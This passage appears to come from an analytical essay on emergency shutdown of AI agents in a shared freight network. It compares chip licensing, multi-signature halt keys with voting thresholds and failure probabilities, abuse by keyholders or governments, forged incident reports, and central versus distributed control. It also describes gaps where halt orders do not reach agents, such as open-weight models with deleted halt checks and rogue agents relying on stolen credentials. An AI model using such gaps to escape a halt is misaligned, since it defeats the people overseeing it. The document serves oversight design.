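The lowest-level checkpoint would be the chip that runs the model. Researcher James Petrie has proposed offline licensing, in which an AI chip works only while it has a signed licence, which expires after a set amount of computing rather than a set time. Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple later proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure would check the chip's work against rules that the parties in charge could update.

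Either scheme could require signatures from several parties, such as rival governments. If two governments both had to sign every licence, either could stop the chips by refusing. Requiring both to sign every update would prevent either from secretly changing the rules, but it would also let either block an urgent security repair. Because the same threshold would have opposite effects on licences and updates, the parties would need to choose a separate threshold for each. Updates need the stronger protection against capture, because whoever can rewrite the rules may be able to remove the licence requirement.

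For the freight network, chip licences would be too slow and too broad. Refusing to renew a licence takes effect only when the current one runs out, which could be weeks later. The cloud provider's chips also serve many other customers, so withholding the licences to stop forty booking agents could stop a hospital's software too. Chip licences make more sense for limiting very large computing projects, where a delay of days matters less and one owner uses thousands of chips for a single purpose.

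### Agents that no halt order reaches

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run agents on a private machine. The machine's owner can delete any halt check from the software. The agents need no credential from a central issuer to run the model, write code or use that machine.

The halt authority also has no power over operators who never accepted its trust anchor, even if they do business with the freight companies every day. Their hosts cannot verify that a halt order is genuine, and the operators have no duty to obey it.

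Howlett proposes cutting such agents off from the market. Every participating service would require a signed badge and look it up in a public registry before accepting a connection. An agent whose badge had been revoked could keep using the resources it already had, but could not buy computing, data or other services from participants. Howlett argues that this works without universal adoption if most of the important services check badges.

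That argument is persuasive for businesses that depend on those services. It is weaker for criminals, because an agent needs only one supplier that does not check, and the agent may already have stolen passwords or machines. The live lookup also raises the same problem browser makers faced in deciding what to do when a revocation check gets no answer.

The freight companies could apply the same idea on a smaller scale. A2A lets an agent's operator mark an extension as required, and the agent must then return an error to any client that does not support it. The companies could write an extension for presenting a current permit and require it for every booking and payment. An outsider's agents could still run, but they could not move freight or money through the network.

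### Two signatures for a short halt, five for a long one

Earlier calculations showed that no single threshold suits both a fast halt and a widespread one, so the freight network could use two. Any two of the seven keyholders can order a short halt, which stops up to fifty named agents of one company for six hours. Extending a halt, widening it to more agents, or ending it early takes five signatures.

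We calculated the percentages below using the earlier formulas, assuming that each keyholder has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest.

| Order | Signatures | Chance that enough keyholders are dishonest | Failure if 90% can be reached | Failure if 50% can be reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, narrow halt | 2 of 7 | 4.4% | 0.0006% | 6.3% |
| Extension or wider halt | 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% | 77% |

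The design accepts a fairly high risk of a corrupt pair because a pair can do only limited damage. At the earlier rate of $100 a minute for idle agents, a six-hour halt would cost $36,000. A well-timed halt could cost more, for instance if the pair stopped a rival's agents just before a bidding deadline.

Ending a halt early takes five signatures so that the four companies, which lose money whenever agents stop, cannot cancel a halt without the agreement of the cloud provider, the regulator or the laboratory. This makes it harder to end a halt early when some keyholders are dishonest. If two are, all five honest keyholders have to sign. With each reachable 90% of the time, they would manage this 59% of the time, compared with 92% if the threshold were four.

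Every owner should also be able to stop its own agents at any time, without anyone else's signature. The shared key is for cases where the owner does not know about a problem, cannot act or refuses to.

### When the halt runs out during an emergency

Suppose two keyholders halt the shipping line's agents at 22:30. The halt expires at 04:30, when most of the other keyholders are still asleep. If only half can be reached, there is a 77% chance of getting too few signatures to extend the halt, in which case the agents would restart during the emergency.

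A twelve-hour halt solves most of this problem. If night lasts from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., every twelve-hour halt includes at least two hours of daytime. The longer limit doubles the cost of a malicious halt to $72,000.

Suppose each keyholder has a 50% chance of being reachable within thirty minutes and a 90% chance within twelve hours, and everyone reached is willing to sign. The network would then get both the first halt and the extension about 92% of the time. Under a single 4-of-7 rule, half of all attempts to get the first halt within thirty minutes would fail. The short halt gives people time to wake up, read the evidence and consult a lawyer.

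Keyholders who can be reached may still be unwilling to extend a halt. Any three can prevent an extension by doing nothing, and the companies have a financial reason to do so. If four keyholders want the halt to continue, they can split into two pairs and sign two short halts in a row, for 24 hours in total. After that, companies that still consider the agents dangerous can refuse to deal with them.

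### Repeated halts by changing pairs

The same technique lets dishonest keyholders prolong a halt. Without a limit, two of them could keep the agents stopped forever by signing a new order every twelve hours, even though a halt that long is supposed to require five signatures. This would cost about $1 million a week.

The limit should apply to each keyholder rather than each pair, because three dishonest keyholders can form three different pairs and four can form six. If the hosts let each keyholder sign only one short halt a week, two or three dishonest keyholders can cause one halt a week, four can cause two, and all seven keyholders together can order at most three.

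The hosts can enforce this only if they know who signed. A FROST or BLS signature hides that, so the short halt needs a multisignature. The limit must also cover all companies and agents together. Otherwise the pair could stop agents 1 to 50 on Monday and agents 51 to 100 on Tuesday.

A corrupt pair could still cause twelve hours of disruption every week until somebody removed them. If replacing a keyholder required five signatures, the five honest members could do it only if they all agreed. If three members were dishonest, the remaining four could not replace anyone. The members' contract should therefore let a court or an arbitrator suspend a keyholder who has clearly abused the power.

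### A forged incident report

An attacker can also deceive honest keyholders into signing a wrongful halt. Suppose the attacker sends all seven a forged report that a company's agents are breaking into outside systems, and each keyholder independently has a 50% chance of believing it. The attacker then has a 94% chance of getting the two signatures needed for a short halt.

If the keyholders had to make the five-signature decision immediately, at least five would believe the report 23% of the time. With twelve hours to examine the hosts' logs, each keyholder's chance of being deceived might fall to 10%, and the chance that at least five are deceived would then be 0.018%. This calculation holds only if they check different evidence rather than all asking the same monitoring company.

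A patient attacker could exploit the weekly limit by forging reports until the keyholders can no longer order a short halt, then starting the real attack. Each forged report that succeeds uses up two keyholders' short halts for the week. After one false alarm, five keyholders remain, and the chance that fewer than two can be reached at night rises from 6.3% to 19%. After two false alarms, it is 50%. After three, only one keyholder is left, and nobody can order a short halt until the following week.

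To prevent this, any five keyholders should be able to restore the used signatures after reviewing the incident. They can do this during the day, when five signatures are easier to get. Three successful forgeries in one week should also make the network change how it confirms reports.

### An order from a government

In the earlier test of the keyholders' independence, three of the seven keyholders (the manufacturer, the bank and the regulator) were in Germany, two were elsewhere in the EU and two were in the United States. No single country could force a halt under a 4-of-7 rule.

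Under the two-signature rule, however, either the German or the US government could obtain a short halt by compelling keyholders in its own territory. The network could prevent this by requiring the two signatures to come from different countries. That would exclude four of the 21 possible pairs and raise the chance of failing to get a short halt at night from 6.3% to 10%.

A more serious weakness of the five-signature rule is that five of the seven keyholders are in the EU, so an order binding throughout the EU could compel enough of them to extend a halt or stop the whole network. Requiring at least one signature from outside the EU would prevent this, and would raise the chance of failure only from 2.6% to 3.2% when 90% of keyholders can be reached. But the US government could then block every extension by ordering both American keyholders to refuse. It would be better to replace one of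 the EU keyholders with one from a third region, so that no single legal order could compel five keyholders.

A government often does not need the halt key. German authorities can order the manufacturer directly, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic. A government needs the key mainly to stop agents belonging to companies it cannot order directly. For those cases, the keyholders' contract should require them to tell one another about a legal demand unless the law forbids it, so that the others can examine the order before adding their signatures.

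### The case for central control

Supporters of central control argue that a single well-run system is safer than scattered decisions. The Model Context Protocol's developers say that when employees authorise each tool themselves, security teams can't enforce a consistent policy and have no central record. With the protocol's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, an administrator sets the rules once, and one log covers every connection. Aaron Parecki of Okta, the first identity provider to support the extension, describes identity as "a centralized governance plane". Anthropic and Microsoft are also adopting the extension.

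Central control is also faster. A company can pay one administrator to stay awake at night, and that person does not have to persuade anybody. Similarly, in blockchain pause committees, small groups usually acted faster than councils.

This case is convincing within one company. The company already has the right to stop its agents, and it bears most of the consequences of a mistake. It still needs protection against misuse of a stolen administrator account, like the one the Stryker attacker used. InfoQ also stresses that companies need their own controls over what agents do after gaining access.

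The argument is much weaker when the agents belong to competitors. If the cloud provider held the only halt key, the shipping line would have to trust the provider never to misuse the key for commercial advantage or let it be stolen. A neutral operator, such as an industry association, would reduce the conflict of interest but still be a single target for thieves and governments. Companies that do not want to run a quorum could accept this risk if the operator could order only short, narrow halts.

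### The case against a network-wide halt key

The opposite objection is that nobody should be able to stop the whole network, even with five signatures. Critics of Arbitrum's council made a similar objection to its power to freeze accounts. Aylward's draft warns that attackers could hack the halt authority or a government could legally compel it, and gives the most sensitive agents a way to resist if that happens. The digital-dollar protocol Sky went further and retired its emergency shutdown.

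Howlett provides for large-scale stops but prefers to deal with rogue agents by excluding them. In the draft's summary, Howlett promises "no pursuit, no termination" for those outside the system. The freight network could rely on this approach alone. Each company would stop its own agents and refuse requests from other agents it considered dangerous, so there would be no key to steal or seize.

This would reduce the companies' ability to coordinate. If each of the four companies has a 90% chance of stopping its own agents in time, all four will do so only 66% of the time, while a five-signature order would be ready 97% of the time. This comparison overstates the shared key's advantage, because hosts may ignore an order even when it is ready. Separate stops also work well if the companies can cut their agents' connections to one another, since the agents left running can then harm only their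 owner and outsiders.

Whether the wider power is worth its risk therefore depends on how quickly trouble can spread between the companies. If a faulty booking agent mostly produces bad bookings at one company, short halts and refused connections are enough, and the network should leave out the power to halt everyone. If agents share credentials or can install software on one another's hosts, companies deciding separately may act too late, and a five-signature halt is easier to justify. Agents whose sudden stop could injure people, such as those running a chemical plant, should be exempt from that halt and have their own shutdown procedure.
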